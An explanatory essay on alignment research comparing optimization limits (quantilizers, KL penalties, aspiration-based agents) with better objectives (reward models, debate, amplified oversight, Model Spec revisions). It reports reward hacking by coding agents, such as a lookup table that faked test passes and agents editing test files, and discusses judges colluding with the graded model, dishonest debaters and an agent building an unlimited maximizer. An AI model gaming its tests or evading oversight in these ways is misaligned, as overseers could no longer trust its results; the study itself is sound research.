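# Dividing alignment research between limiting optimization and improving the objective

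## The two kinds of work and what it means to prioritize between them

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their designers and users want. Nobody can measure that directly, so developers train and select systems by a measurable stand-in, such as ratings from people, grades from another model or the number of tests a program passes. A stand-in usually tracks what people want at first, but tends to stop doing so once a system pursues it hard enough. Researchers can respond by making the system pursue the stand-in less hard (optimization-limiting work) or by bringing the stand-in closer to what people want (objective-improving work). How the field should divide its effort between the two has been an open question since at least 2016, when one research agenda included both.

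Coding agents, AI systems that write and revise software over many steps, show how a stand-in fails. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents 30 programming tasks, each with visible tests that the agent could run and hidden tests that it never saw. The hidden tests added no new requirements; they only combined features that the visible tests checked one at a time. In one task the agent had to write a compiler for the programming language C, while an outer search program kept requesting new versions and favoured those that passed the most visible tests. At one stage the search held a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It finally selected a 2,900-line lookup table that recognized each visible test and returned an answer the agent had obtained from an existing compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible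 tests and none of the hidden ones.

A developer could respond to this result in two ways. One is to optimize less, for instance by ending the search while it still held the genuine compiler. That would have preserved real work, but the compiler failed more than half of the hidden tests. The other is to write better tests. Zhao and colleagues tried this by adding visible tests that combined features, with mixed results. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task, but grew by 25 percentage points on the C compiler. They did not try early stopping, but they tracked the gap during the searches and found that more searching did not reliably close it. Outright cheating with lookup tables was rare in their runs. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One such database passed every visible test but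 only 35% of the hidden ones.

### The terms and the training formula

In this example, the true objective is a working compiler, and the proxy is the pass rate on the visible tests. The lookup table is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

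A program can compute the proxy for a compiler, and researchers call a score of that sort a verifiable reward. No program can tell whether a chatbot's advice was kind or its summary fair. For such tasks developers train a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's outputs. Human raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give each response a number, so that the gap between two numbers predicts how likely raters are to prefer one response to the other. The developers then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the subject, give the standard formula, here in slightly simplified notation:

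maximize over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is a response, and π is the policy, which is the model in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. The first term is the average score r that the reward model gives to the policy's responses. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. To compute the divergence, one takes responses that the policy writes, divides each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. If the policy wrote only the best-scoring 1% of what the reference policy would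 have written, each of those responses would be 100 times more likely than before, and the divergence would be the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6.

Optimization pressure is how hard a policy is pushed toward a high proxy score. Researchers often measure it with KL divergence, but other measures suit other settings. The compiler search never retrained the agent, for example, so the number of search steps is the natural measure there.

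Objective-improving work changes r. Optimization-limiting work leaves r alone and changes β, the amount of drift allowed, or the length of training. The policy that maximizes the formula multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Suppose the reward model overrates a bad response by one point. That error makes the response 2.7 times likelier than it should be when β is 1, and about 22,000 times likelier when β is 0.1. A better reward model shrinks the error itself. A larger β reduces the error's effect on the policy, but it reduces the effect of genuine quality in the same proportion. Actual training seldom reaches the ideal policy, so these figures indicate little more than the direction of the effect. They still explain why limits tend to reduce performance, since limiting how far a system can exploit mistakes in its reward also limits how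 much it can learn from what the reward gets right.

Correcting the reward avoids that loss, but somebody has to find the mistake first. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives this as the reason to study limits on optimization, since a system that optimizes less may avoid a bad exploit even when its overseers cannot detect the bad behaviour during training.

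### What belongs to each family

The main methods of optimization-limiting work are these:

- KL penalties charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and KL budgets cap the distance.
- Early stopping ends training or search before the proxy and the true objective come apart.
- Quantilizers pick at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, ranked by the proxy, which puts a ceiling on expected harm.
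- Satisficers take the first action whose score passes a set threshold.
- Short planning horizons keep later outcomes from rewarding earlier steps, so that a plan which prepares an exploit several steps ahead earns nothing extra.

Objective-improving work includes richer test suites of the kind that Zhao and colleagues tried, and beyond those:

- Better preference data records separate judgments on separate qualities of a response in place of one overall verdict.
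- Better reward models remove the credit that responses gain from length or formatting, or write out a critique before giving a score.
- Rubrics break a judgment into explicit items that a grader checks one by one.
- Amplified oversight, also known as scalable oversight, gives people AI help so that they can judge outputs they could not judge alone.
- Value learning infers what people want from their behaviour, statements or feedback.

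Some methods involve both kinds of work. Researchers at Google DeepMind describe a way to limit planning when training coding agents. No single stretch of training covers both writing tests and writing code, so an agent gains nothing by first writing easy tests and then passing them. But an overseer rates whether each step looks sensible, which replaces the missing long-run reward, so the method also depends on a good overseer.

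### How the division arose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had worked mainly on the mathematics of idealized reasoning agents. It then committed half of its research team, three people, to a new machine learning programme for at least a year (MIRI, 2016). *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out the programme's agenda, which groups eight problems under two broad aims. "Value specification" means making it easier to write down intended goals as objective functions. "Error tolerance" means designing systems that avoid serious side effects even when the objective is somewhat wrong. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that the line between the aims can blur, as it has for the oversight of AI systems. The chart in MIRI's announcement of the agenda, *New paper* (2016), places oversight under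 error tolerance, whereas Google DeepMind's researchers now treat amplified oversight as a way to improve the training signal.

Mild optimization, the seventh of the eight problems, is the design of systems that pursue a goal "without trying too hard". The wiki entry *Mild optimization*, on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a system told to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a maximizer keeps spending resources to make it slightly more probable that the car is pink. Satisficing, which accepts any plan that meets a set threshold, only partly solves this, because a plan that uses up every available resource also meets a threshold of 95% certainty.

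Taylor and colleagues described mild optimization as a wide-open field. The working examples they gave were makeshift: early stopping, and computer game opponents whose search depth programmers limited so that people would enjoy playing against them. As a next step, they proposed building games with deliberate glitches to see which methods could reach a high score without using the glitches.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a second agenda led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain, came out the same summer and stayed closer to the machine learning of the time. MIRI's chart matches several topics across the two documents, including oversight and side effects, but shows no counterpart in *Concrete Problems* for mild optimization.

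Reward modelling then took most of the effort. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues described RLHF and related methods as central to steering large language models. The KL penalty spread with RLHF because it is part of the formula, and it is the one limit that most developers have used. Quantilizers and satisficers have been used less. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote in 2025 that most designs for limited optimization had never been tested in a frontier system, and that the notable exception was combining short planning horizons with an overseer's approval.

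Meanwhile, fixing rewards has become everyday engineering. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open-weight models on coding problems after exposing them to facts about the testing software. In all four, the pass rate under the default tests rose above the rate under a stricter checker. Developers who find this problem in their own training runs mostly close the loopholes. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, found that agents edited the test files at rates of 2.4 to 19.4%, and responded by withholding the tests until grading. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes a language model, went further and used a dedicated "hack agent" to search the model's training environments for leaks. The agent found many exploits that the developers had never seen during training.

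These repairs and better judges both help, but neither fully solves the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a grader that agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time left much less room for exploitation than one that agreed 76 to 82% of the time. But the panel still rejected 15 to 28% of the rubric items that the stronger grader newly credited during training.

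### Prioritizing as a question about the next researcher

Someone who asks which kind of work matters more may be asking about the whole of each field, or about what one more person would add. Only the second question bears directly on where a new researcher or a new grant should go. The usual tool for answering it is a framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness, which the grant-maker now known as Coefficient Giving first created. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a nonprofit that gives career advice, turns the three words into quantities:

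- Importance is the good done for each percent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources that one extra person represents.

Multiplying the factors cancels the intermediate units and leaves the good done by one extra person. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which predates the 2016 programme, used similar reasoning within alignment and gave "tractable, uncrowded, focused" among its reasons for choosing topics.

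One more researcher can contribute more in the less productive field, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people work on improving objectives and 10 on limiting optimization, and both groups work on the same problem, so importance is equal. Doubling the large group would solve 20% of what remains of the problem, and doubling the small group would solve 1%. One more person would enlarge the large group by 0.1% and solve about 0.02% of the problem there. In the small group, that person would add 10% and solve about 0.1%, five times as much. The next researcher should therefore work on limiting optimization, even though improving objectives is by far the more productive field. The advice reverses if doubling the small group would solve less than 0.2% of the problem. The advantage of joining the small group also shrinks as more people do so, because the first to arrive take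 the best opportunities.

80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only when others have stayed away for bad reasons. If developers passed over quantilizers because the resulting systems were much less useful, the small number of people working on them is a reason for caution. The organisation also notes that narrow problems look better than broad ones, so comparing quantilizers with "learning human values" would favour quantilizers through wording alone. Companies improve reward models to make better products, though nobody labels this safety work. 80,000 Hours would leave such indirect effort out of the headcount but expect it to make the problem harder for a newcomer to advance.

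Researchers have reached three conclusions about how to divide the work. Google DeepMind's researchers are close to an objective-first view. They centre their approach on amplified oversight and do not expect uniform limits on optimization to be worth the lost performance. Supporters of limits reply that every objective will contain undiscovered flaws, and that systems that optimize less hard will exploit them less, though the *Mild optimization* entry warns against leaving known flaws in place for that reason. Wang and colleagues argue for doing both, because limiting optimization does not fix an unreliable reward, and even a fixed reward would fail if optimized without limit. The disagreement depends on whether anyone can build a good enough objective, whether limits can work without too great a loss of performance, how neglected each kind of work is, and how much time is left before AI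 systems become powerful enough that a failed proxy does lasting damage.

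## The case for putting the objective first

On the objective-first view, reward hacking is a fault in the reward, and most of the effort should go into repairing it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is the fullest recent statement close to this view. It describes two lines of defence for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goal. Developers use amplified oversight to get good judgments of the model's behaviour, train on those judgments, and then look for unusual situations in which it still behaves badly. The second, in case that training fails, is to monitor the model and restrict what it can access. The paper lists limits on optimization separately, under "safer design patterns", which can support the main defences but cannot make a system safe on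 their own.

### Why Google DeepMind expects limits to cost too much

Google DeepMind's researchers consider two agents that optimize less, the satisficer and the quantilizer. The case for both rests on an intuition from Taylor and colleagues that finding an exploit takes more optimization than finding the behaviour the designers wanted. If so, a system that stops searching early will usually find the intended behaviour rather than an exploit. The DeepMind researchers do not dispute this intuition, but they object that such an agent would plan and act less well at everything it does, so they do not expect the method to be worth the lost performance.

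The loss is hard to avoid because developers want the limit as protection against flaws in the reward that they have not found. Since they do not know which tasks are affected, they have to apply the limit to all of them, which also weakens the agent where the reward is correct. Suppose the reward is flawed on 10 tasks in 1,000. A quantilizer set to the top tenth gives up its best plan on the other 990 as well. On routine work, a plan from the top tenth may be nearly as good as the best one. But on a hard problem where only one plan in a million succeeds, a random pick from the top tenth finds it once in 100,000 attempts on average. The loss is therefore greatest on the difficult problems for which people most want advanced AI.

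Limiting optimization also gives little protection when cheating is easier than the task. For example, deleting a failing test takes less search than repairing the program, and LEGO-RL reports that coding agents sometimes tamper with their tests.

Still, the verdict is a forecast. The researchers do not measure how much performance such methods lose, and they call for experiments on whether the methods could become competitive. The verdict also covers only how an agent plans once it is in use. KL penalties and early stopping act during training, where the researchers describe only a trade-off in which a model that explores less will discover fewer exploits but also fewer creative solutions.

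The researchers are more hopeful about agents that allow for errors in their own beliefs about the world. Such an agent can try to keep its regret small, where regret is the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved had it known the facts. Suppose one plan scores 10 if the agent's main assumption is true and 0 if it is false, while a second plan scores 7 if it is true and 6 if it is false. An agent that considers the assumption 90% likely expects 9 points from the first plan and 6.9 from the second, so a maximizer takes the first. But the first plan could fall 6 points short of the better choice, and the second at most 3. An agent that minimizes its largest possible regret therefore takes the second plan, giving up 2.1 expected points to limit how far short it could fall. The researchers accept that the purest versions of such rules would greatly reduce performance,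 but think it may be possible to improve on them greatly and keep the safety benefit.

The objection to short planning horizons is also milder. Imposed crudely, they would leave agents unable to plan for the long term, which many uses require. An overseer's approval can make up for some of this, since a programmer can often see that a test covers an important case without having thought of that case first. Combining short horizons with approval prevented some reward hacking in an experiment with language model agents, though a powerful enough agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

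This ranking is for a company that may have to act soon. The researchers consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that developers can quickly add to existing training. They do not want all research to focus on such methods. Albanie, one of the researchers, told Filan in the podcast interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive is a reason to keep some diversity in the research portfolio.

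### How amplified oversight works

Human ratings stop working as a reward once a model knows so much more than its raters that they cannot tell good output from bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls instead for feedback as good as a human judge would give if they understood every reason the model had for producing the output and could reflect without limit. Nobody can meet that standard unaided, so in amplified oversight AI systems do the searching and explaining, and the person answers a smaller question.

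Google DeepMind plans to concentrate on a version called debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's output. Applied to a model that drafts legal contracts, it could run like this:

1. The model drafts a contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check.
2. A second copy of the model searches the draft for flaws, points the judge to the few lines that contain one, and explains the problem.
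3. The first copy defends the draft, and the second can answer the defence.
4. The judge, who knows what the client wanted, reads those lines and the arguments about them, and decides whether the flaw is real.
5. The decision becomes a reward. A real flaw costs the first copy and benefits the second, and a false alarm does the reverse. Reinforcement learning then makes both flaws and false alarms rarer.

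Such judgments cost too much to collect for every training example, so developers can gather a limited number and train a reward model to predict them, or instruct a language model to judge in the same way. That model then scores the remaining outputs, and its score is the r in the training formula. A judgment about which of two outputs is better provides only about one bit of information, however much thought went into it, so researchers are also trying to train on written corrections and on ratings of each step in a long task.

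Debate extends a simpler procedure, in which an AI system critiques an output and a person uses the critique to rate it. In one experiment, raters who used critiques caught more bugs in code than raters who worked alone. But a rater may be unable to tell whether a critique is right, and in a debate the other side can attack it. The judge follows a single line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones, relying on each side to steer toward the other's weakest point. In an idealized model with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe extends well beyond the problems whose answers the judge could check alone.

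All this depends on lies being easier to refute than to sustain, and dishonest debaters may have ways around that. For example, they can break a false claim into many smaller claims, only one of which is false, so that even the honest debater cannot find the false one. Judges also have weaknesses, such as preferring answers that are long or that agree with their beliefs.

Experiments on debate up to 2024 gave mixed results. Most used questions about a text that only the debaters could read. In one study, debates between skilled people helped the judges, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. In another, training a model to debate against itself raised a judge's accuracy by about 4%. When judge and debaters had the same information, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weaker judge model directly. Google DeepMind's researchers chose debate largely for its theoretical properties.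 Their preference for oversight over limits is therefore a judgment, since neither approach had been convincingly tested on advanced systems.

### What a better objective buys

If true quality rises as a system optimizes, peaks, and then falls once the system starts to exploit its reward, a limit can at best stop the system at the peak. A better reward can raise the peak, as experiments with larger reward models suggest. For example, stopping the compiler search in time would have preserved a real but unfinished compiler, but finishing it would have required a proxy that favoured the missing features. This argument assumes that attempts to improve the reward succeed, however, and the extra tests that Zhao and colleagues wrote for the compiler made matters worse.

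Companies also have their own reasons to adopt better objectives. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), a review of research on learned rewards, puts the lack of reward signals first among the obstacles to using reinforcement learning on more tasks. A company that wants to train an agent for legal drafting must first find a way to score drafts, so it has a use for any method that scores them better.

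A developer that limits its product in a way that makes it less useful may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Google DeepMind's researchers fear that competition could set off a race to the bottom on safety, and want broad agreement on standards to prevent it. Safety methods that also improve performance depend less on such an agreement. One example is having models reason in written steps before answering, which tends to improve their performance and makes them easier to oversee.

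### Scientific competence as a safeguard

Roger Dearnaley argues in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner* that some capable systems would restrain themselves without any special limit. His argument applies to value learners, which try to predict what people want while acting on their best current prediction. He also assumes that the system can do scientific research, because he finds it hard to see how an AI without that ability could improve itself rapidly.

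Scientists often have to act before they know which hypothesis is right. Suppose a chemist measures 100 compounds with an imprecise instrument and picks the one with the highest reading. That reading is probably too high, because an error in the compound's favor helped it rank first. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and it is closely related to Goodhart's law. A competent chemist discounts the reading, and also takes more care under untested conditions, where a theory can fail.

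Dearnaley applies these habits to human values. A value learner's model of what people want is another uncertain theory with a limited range. If a plan scores extremely well but leads to a world unlike any the learner has evidence about, the learner should doubt the score. It should assume that a mistake there would probably make things worse, so it should reject most drastic plans and study human preferences further before going on. A learner that could not reason this way would make the same errors in the laboratory, which would make it a poor scientist and therefore less dangerous. By this argument, special limits on optimization should become less necessary as value learners get better at science.

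The learner still limits its optimization, but only where its evidence is thin. It optimizes fully elsewhere, which avoids the across-the-board loss that Google DeepMind's researchers expect from quantilizers. This argument assumes that developers will build value learners, which is doubtful. They train today's language models to score well on a reward, and a model can be good at handling statistical error in its work without treating that reward as uncertain evidence of what people want. Technical skill alone has not produced restraint. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions an autonomous agent that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

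Dearnaley also knew of no way to get all the necessary reasoning from a neural network alone with current training methods. A later comment on the essay cites evidence that deep networks come close to ideal statistical updating on the information in their prompt, which might provide part of that reasoning.

### How developers act on this view

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, and revising it is a way of working on the objective directly. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) argues that models which take more consequential actions need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.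 OpenAI calls the first the foundation.

The revision warns against two familiar proxies, the literal wording of an instruction and the user's immediate approval. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility but should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports another example from the document. A model helping someone compare job offers may consider that the person once mentioned wanting predictable hours, provided it states the assumption and lets the person correct it.

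For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements.

The revision is partly about better goals, but it also adds guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, which would matter most if the goals turned out wrong. However, it makes controlling side effects a principle that users can override. thezvi regrets that change, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already authorize.

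A written description has no effect on a model until developers turn it into training. One way is to have an AI judge grade responses against the text, as Anthropic does in its Constitutional AI method. Vague principles make this hard, and so do easy examples. thezvi complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do when the values conflict. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Spec. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), the company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the document and is exploring new training methods to make them follow it more closely.

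Research on AI judges largely aims to make them harder to fool. Sun and van der Schaar describe several approaches. Developers can train a group of reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a score is unreliable. They can also separate the quality of a response from its length, or have the judge reason in writing before it gives a score. The main obstacle is that the model in training keeps producing new responses unlike those the reward model learned from. Rubrics have not removed the problem, since even the stronger grader in the rubric experiment credited items that a reference panel rejected.

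An AI judge could also be misaligned and deliberately pass bad behaviour by the model it grades. Developers can test for this by constructing examples of bad behaviour and checking whether the judge reports them. Google DeepMind's researchers expect such tests to work well, because a misaligned judge would have to stay silent almost every time. If it reported the behaviour even half the time, the penalties would probably be enough to train the behaviour away.

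### Commercial funding and faster capabilities

If better judges make better products, companies may pay for them without help from safety researchers. Sun and van der Schaar use "alignment" and "post-training" interchangeably to mean any optimization that gives a trained language model particular capabilities. They also point out that OpenAI's users continuously supply data about their preferences. A safety researcher improving a chatbot's ordinary reward model would be adding to work that companies already have good reason to do.

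Commercial demand is probably weaker for amplified oversight, because customers complain about errors they notice and amplified oversight is for errors that people would miss. It may also bring little immediate return. Google DeepMind's researchers observe that ordinary human feedback already handles simple tasks quite well, while tasks complex enough to need debate may be too hard for current models to learn from. The objection is therefore stronger against general reward modelling than against research on judging work that people cannot check, which gives someone who accepts the objective-first view a reason to choose that research.

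A second worry is that better rewards speed up AI capabilities as much as safety. If a lack of rewards keeps reinforcement learning out of many fields, a reliable judge of contracts or experimental designs would let developers train AI much more intensively in those fields. Google DeepMind's researchers count this as a benefit, and hope that people will one day use debate to judge AI proposals for carbon capture and new drugs. Dearnaley's argument implies something similar, because if one skill makes a system both a good scientist and a careful learner of values, teaching it also makes the system more powerful.

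Supporters can reply that developers will train on these tasks anyway, and that a better judge replaces one that would have been easier to exploit. That is a good answer where training is already under way. But where developers were waiting for a usable reward, a somewhat better judge could lead them to start training they would otherwise not have done, exposing its remaining errors to strong optimization. The benefit also depends on which errors the research removes. Correcting a judge's preference for long answers mostly improves the product, while teaching it to catch convincing but false arguments protects against failures that customers would never report.

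## The case for working on limits

Researchers who want more work on limits expect every reward to contain errors its designers missed, and expect a strong optimizer to find them. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, introduced the quantilizer in 2015 for this reason, and Jeremy Gillen worked out in 2023 how tight its limit should be. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads a project on agents that aim for a target range instead of a maximum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote the *Mild optimization* entry, wants limits for AI systems with a single bounded task, such as painting one car.

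The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), examines why a strong optimizer would do damage. In the model he discusses, the world has several features that people value, and the proxy covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one feature eventually means lowering another. The proxy score is highest only when every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level. If one of those features were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature inside the proxy, which would increase the score.

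In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness and beauty but measure only happiness. If both start at 3, maximizing happiness raises it to about 4.25 and cuts beauty to zero, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, the same maximization raises the total slightly. Maximization does harm only when the loss in unmeasured features outweighs the gain in measured ones. Neth finds this plausible for much of what people care about, but the proof does not show how soon the harm begins.

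One could run a system until things get worse, then stop it and write a better proxy. Neth calls this "chill optimization" and points out that people may not notice the decline, because the damage comes late or other events hide it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, adds that some failures appear only when optimization is strong enough, so tests with weaker optimization would miss them.

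Strong optimization can also undermine safety measures. An agent that tries as hard as it can to minimize its side effects may find a flaw in how its designers measure them. Yudkowsky therefore wants mild optimization in addition to low impact and a bounded task.

### How a quantilizer works

A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, written γ, which assigns a probability to each possible action. A model of what a competent person would do could serve as γ. The agent then chooses in four steps:

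1. It draws a large number of candidate actions from γ, say 10,000.
2. It scores each candidate with the proxy and ranks them.
3. It keeps the top fraction q. If q is 0.01, it keeps 100 candidates.
4. It picks one of those at random and carries it out.

At q = 1 the agent only imitates γ. As q approaches zero, it turns into a maximizer.

The safety guarantee depends on how much this procedure can raise the probability of any one action. Under γ, the actions that survive step 3 have a total probability of q. The agent always picks one of them, so their probabilities must now add up to 1, which means that each grows by a factor of 1/q. All other actions drop to zero. If p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, then:

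p(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a would do, which can be zero but not negative. Expected harm is the sum of each action's harm multiplied by its probability, so:

E_p[c] = Σ p(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a) / q) · c(a) = (1/q) · E_γ[c]

The agent's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of sampling actions directly from the trusted distribution γ. Suppose one in a million actions drawn from γ is catastrophic, and the proxy mistakenly ranks that action first. A maximizer would take it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would take it at most 100 times as often as sampling from γ would, or once in 10,000 choices. This limit holds even if nobody knows which action is catastrophic.

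MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper applies this to a system asked to cure cancer. The system could reduce cancer rates by making another terminal illness more common. If that plan has very low probability under γ, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, however well it scores.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee scores higher on the proxy. Ryan Carey explains the argument in *When to use quantilization* (2019). If a strategy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as γ does, and that action causes all the harm, the strategy breaks the bound. To meet the bound however harm is distributed across actions, a strategy must therefore keep the probability of every action within 1/q times its probability under γ. A quantilizer gets the highest score within this limit by giving the top-scoring actions their maximum probability and the others none.

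A comment on *Explained simply: Quantilizers* treats this proof as the important part of Taylor's work, since the KL penalty already keeps a policy near a trusted one. But the KL penalty limits only the average departure from the trusted policy, and a policy can keep that average low while making one rare action far more likely. For example, a policy could take the one-in-a-million catastrophic action a third of the time and still have a smaller KL divergence from γ than a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

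The bound also applies to good actions, which causes the loss of performance that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* objects to. As a partial remedy, Taylor suggests that designers require low impact only within a chosen domain and leave the agent freer elsewhere.

### Setting the limit from the proxy's reliability

Designers have to choose q in Taylor's bound without knowing how much harm γ contains or how much would be too much. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt and colleagues, 2017) listed how to build an agent that adapts its own threshold as an open problem. Gillen's solution is to calculate q from the proxy's accuracy on ordinary behaviour, which developers can estimate by testing the proxy on examples they held back from training.

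A simpler version that Taylor had already proved shows the idea. Let U be the proxy score and V the true value, and suppose that the two differ by at most k on average across actions drawn from γ. Overestimating an action is a kind of harm, so the quantilizer bound applies to it, and the average overestimate can grow to at most k/q:

E_p[V] ≥ E_p[U] − k/q

Lowering q raises the first term, because the agent picks from better-scoring actions, but it also increases the possible error. The best q balances the two. Suppose proxy scores under γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k is 0.02. The best q is then 0.2. The agent's average proxy score is 0.9 and the error can lower the average true value by at most 0.1, so the true value is at least 0.8 on average. Plain imitation would guarantee only 0.48. A q of 0.01 would guarantee nothing, because the possible error would be larger than the whole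 scale. If developers improve the proxy until k is 0.005, the best q falls to 0.1 and the guarantee rises to 0.9, so a better proxy allows the agent to optimize harder.

Gillen's own version replaces the single score with a range of guesses about how good each plan is. Developers measure how much probability those guesses gave to the right answers. The agent then considers every account of human values consistent with this measurement, after allowing for the extra error that optimization can cause. It chooses the mix of plans with the best worst case across these accounts. Unlike an ordinary quantilizer, it may also skip the highest-scoring plans if their scores are too uncertain. The guesses need not be sophisticated, and could just become more uncertain the further a plan is from the training examples.

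The method depends on measuring the model's error accurately, and theoretical limits on that error are often loose. Gillen cites one that puts a handwriting classifier's error below about 16%, when the estimated true figure is 1.8%. In the simplified example above, overstating k by that much would make q three times larger than necessary, and the agent would be too cautious. Understating k is more dangerous, because the agent will optimize too hard. This will happen if the people who judge the test examples miss some errors. Reliable judges therefore matter here too, and Gillen intends the method to be combined with value learning. Gillen also concedes that developers will be tempted to bypass a limit that makes their systems less capable.

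### Agents that aim for a range

Heitzig's project, SatisfIA, drops the score that a quantilizer still uses to rank actions. Its introduction, *Aspiration-based designs* (2024), gives reasons to doubt that any function would be safe to maximize. People have never agreed on moral values, and even a complete account of them might be too complex to compute or to check an agent against. In SatisfIA, the user instead describes a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives the example of a shopper who asks for ten apples or oranges, in any mix, at no more than one euro each. The agent has no reason to look for an eleventh piece of fruit or to push the price as low as possible.

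*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, another introduction from the project, explains the simplest version, in which the agent has to make the expected value of one quantity equal a target. The agent first works out the highest and lowest expected values it could reach from each situation. Randomizing between the two extreme plans with the right odds would meet any target in that range, but an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial global temperature might then randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA's agent instead looks at each step for two less extreme actions, one that would fall short of the target and one that would exceed it, and randomizes between them so that the expected result is on target. It then sees what happens and adjusts the target for the remaining steps.

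A version of the researchers' shopping example shows the adjustment. Suppose the agent wants four apples on average, and the market sells packs of three, of which it can buy one or two. If it walks, it is sure to arrive before closing time, so it buys one pack with probability two-thirds and two packs with probability one-third. If it takes public transport, it arrives in time only two times in three, so when it does, it raises its target to six to make up for the times it gets nothing.

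Dima and colleagues extend the method to several quantities at once. The agent starts from a few reference plans whose results surround part of the target set, and steers between them. They prove that the agent will meet the aspiration whenever possible, provided its model of the world is correct and it can never return to an earlier state. Most of the procedure takes computing time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states. They have numerical experiments but no proof for the search for reference plans.

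Usually only one or a few plans maximize a score, but many can satisfy an aspiration, so the agent can favour safer ones. Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent avoid situations in which a fault in it could cause disorder in its surroundings, and that it stay close to behaviour learned from people. The agent would become more likely to choose actions that do well on these criteria, but it would not maximize them either.

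The proof covers only the quantities in the aspiration, which is a weakness compared with the quantilizer. Taylor's bound includes harms that nobody thought to measure, as long as γ seldom causes them. An aspiration-based agent could buy ten pieces of fruit within budget and still do serious damage, unless one of the general safety criteria happened to prevent it. The design is also far from current practice. SatisfIA assumes programmers write the agent's decision procedure by hand, which rules out an agent that consists of a single large neural network.

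### Delegating to a maximizer

Limiting an agent achieves little if it can build another agent without those limits. A satisficer that needs a 95% chance of producing a pink car could build a second AI to maximize that chance. This plan meets the threshold, so the satisficer has no reason to reject it. It could also rewrite itself as a maximizer. The problem can also arise on a smaller scale, because at many points in its planning an agent could take the top-ranked option as easily as a random good one.

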